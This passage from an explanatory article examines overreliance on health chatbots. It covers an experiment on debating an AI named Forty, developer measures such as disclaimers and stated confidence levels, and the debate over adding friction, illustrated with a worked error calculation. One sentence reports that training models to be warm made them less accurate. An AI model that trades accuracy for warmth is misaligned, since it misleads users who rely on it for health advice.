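Szabó and colleagues recruited 65 people online and analysed the results of 61. Each person took four lessons, three on health (exercise and mental health, binge drinking, and dental hygiene) and one on protecting nature. They rated how certain they were of a true statement, had one kind of training or none, and rated their certainty again. They then read a persuasive essay against the statement and gave a final rating. The table shows how far the essay lowered their certainty on a 15-point scale.

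| Training before the essay | Average fall in certainty |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.18 |
| Reading an essay in favour of the true statement | 1.80 |
| Writing refutations of misconceptions | 1.62 |
| Debating with Forty | 0.50 |

The fall was significantly smaller after a debate with Forty than after no training, but a test comparing all four conditions found no significant difference. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, Forty's advantage over no training shrank to 0.32 points, which could easily be due to chance.

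The averages also depend heavily on how the researchers calculated them. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the debate and fell by 0.50 after the essay, which should give a net fall of 0.26 points, but the reported fall from start to finish is 1.35. A likely reason is that Szabó and colleagues removed extreme scores separately for each comparison. People who had only read an essay lost the least certainty from start to finish (0.54 points), though the differences between the kinds of training were not significant.

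Even a clear result would be weak evidence about chatbot answers. Participants read the false claims in an essay straight after the training, on the same topic, and they already believed the true statement. Chatbot users often have no belief to defend. The experiment also had no persuasive essays in favour of true claims that participants doubted, so it could not distinguish people who had become better judges from people who had become harder to persuade of anything.

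### What developers do now

Developers use general disclaimers, links and better answers. ChatGPT and Gemini show a one-line disclaimer of the kind that had no clear effect in the sunscreen experiment.

OpenAI also has physicians rate the chatbot's answers, and it monitors health conversations for factual errors. These steps reduce the errors users see, so they can help even if users still accept nearly every answer.

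Microsoft's design guidance for AI products, which isn't specific to health, recommends that they express doubt in their answers. It uses phrases from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, and adds a numerical version, "I am 60% confident that…". A number like this helps only if answers with that label are right about 60% of the time. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with their own users.

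### The dispute over friction

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots should be harder to trust. Some argue that developers should remove human-like features and add steps that slow users down or make them think. They consider a slightly less pleasant chatbot acceptable if it leads to fewer harmful mistakes.

The opposing view is that making a chatbot sound less human does more harm than it seems to. *Trusting the Search* (2024), a study of trust in health information from Google and ChatGPT, notes that human-like language makes information easier to understand, but also warns that people who trust too much may accept advice blindly. People with little education or no doctor may lose the most if a chatbot becomes less approachable and harder to understand.

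Friction may also drive people away. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports the view that professionals may tolerate friction in high-stakes work, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. This is a prediction, not a measurement. If it is right, a chatbot that adds friction could lose users to one that doesn't, and the friction would protect only the people who stayed.

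People may check a chatbot's answers without being forced to if checking is easy enough. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation, and finds that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. On this account, friction works by adding effort to accepting an answer, whereas a link that opens at the relevant sentence makes the answer easier to check.

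Critics of friction also argue that better answers do more good than friction does. The following example starts with a chatbot that gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and applies the overreliance rates from the meal experiment and the 71% fall in possible factual errors that OpenAI reported.

| | Wrong answers given | Share accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither change | 10 | 64% | 6.4 |
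| Forced effort | 10 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Greater accuracy | 2.9 | 64% | 1.9 |
| Both changes | 2.9 | 48% | 1.4 |

In this example, greater accuracy works much better than forced effort. Even if users stopped checking and accepted every wrong answer from the improved chatbot, they would accept only 2.9 wrong answers. They would also get more right answers, whereas forced effort may lead them to reject some. But the comparison treats all errors as equally serious, and those that remain may be the most serious.

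The two approaches also overlap. Training models to be warm made them less accurate, so a developer who toned down the warmth might reduce errors as well as trust. Friction makes more sense on a few questions than on all of them. At an error rate of 1%, a 30-second wait before every answer would mostly delay correct advice, but a prompt to confirm a child's drug dose with a pharmacist could still be worthwhile. A chatbot can often identify a question about a dose even when it cannot detect an error in its answer.

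However, some dangerous questions look harmless. A question about what can replace chloride does not mention food, so the man who ate sodium bromide would not have seen a warning that appeared only on questions about medicines. If the chatbot had first asked what the replacement was for, it would have delayed him by a few seconds, and his reply could have changed the answer.
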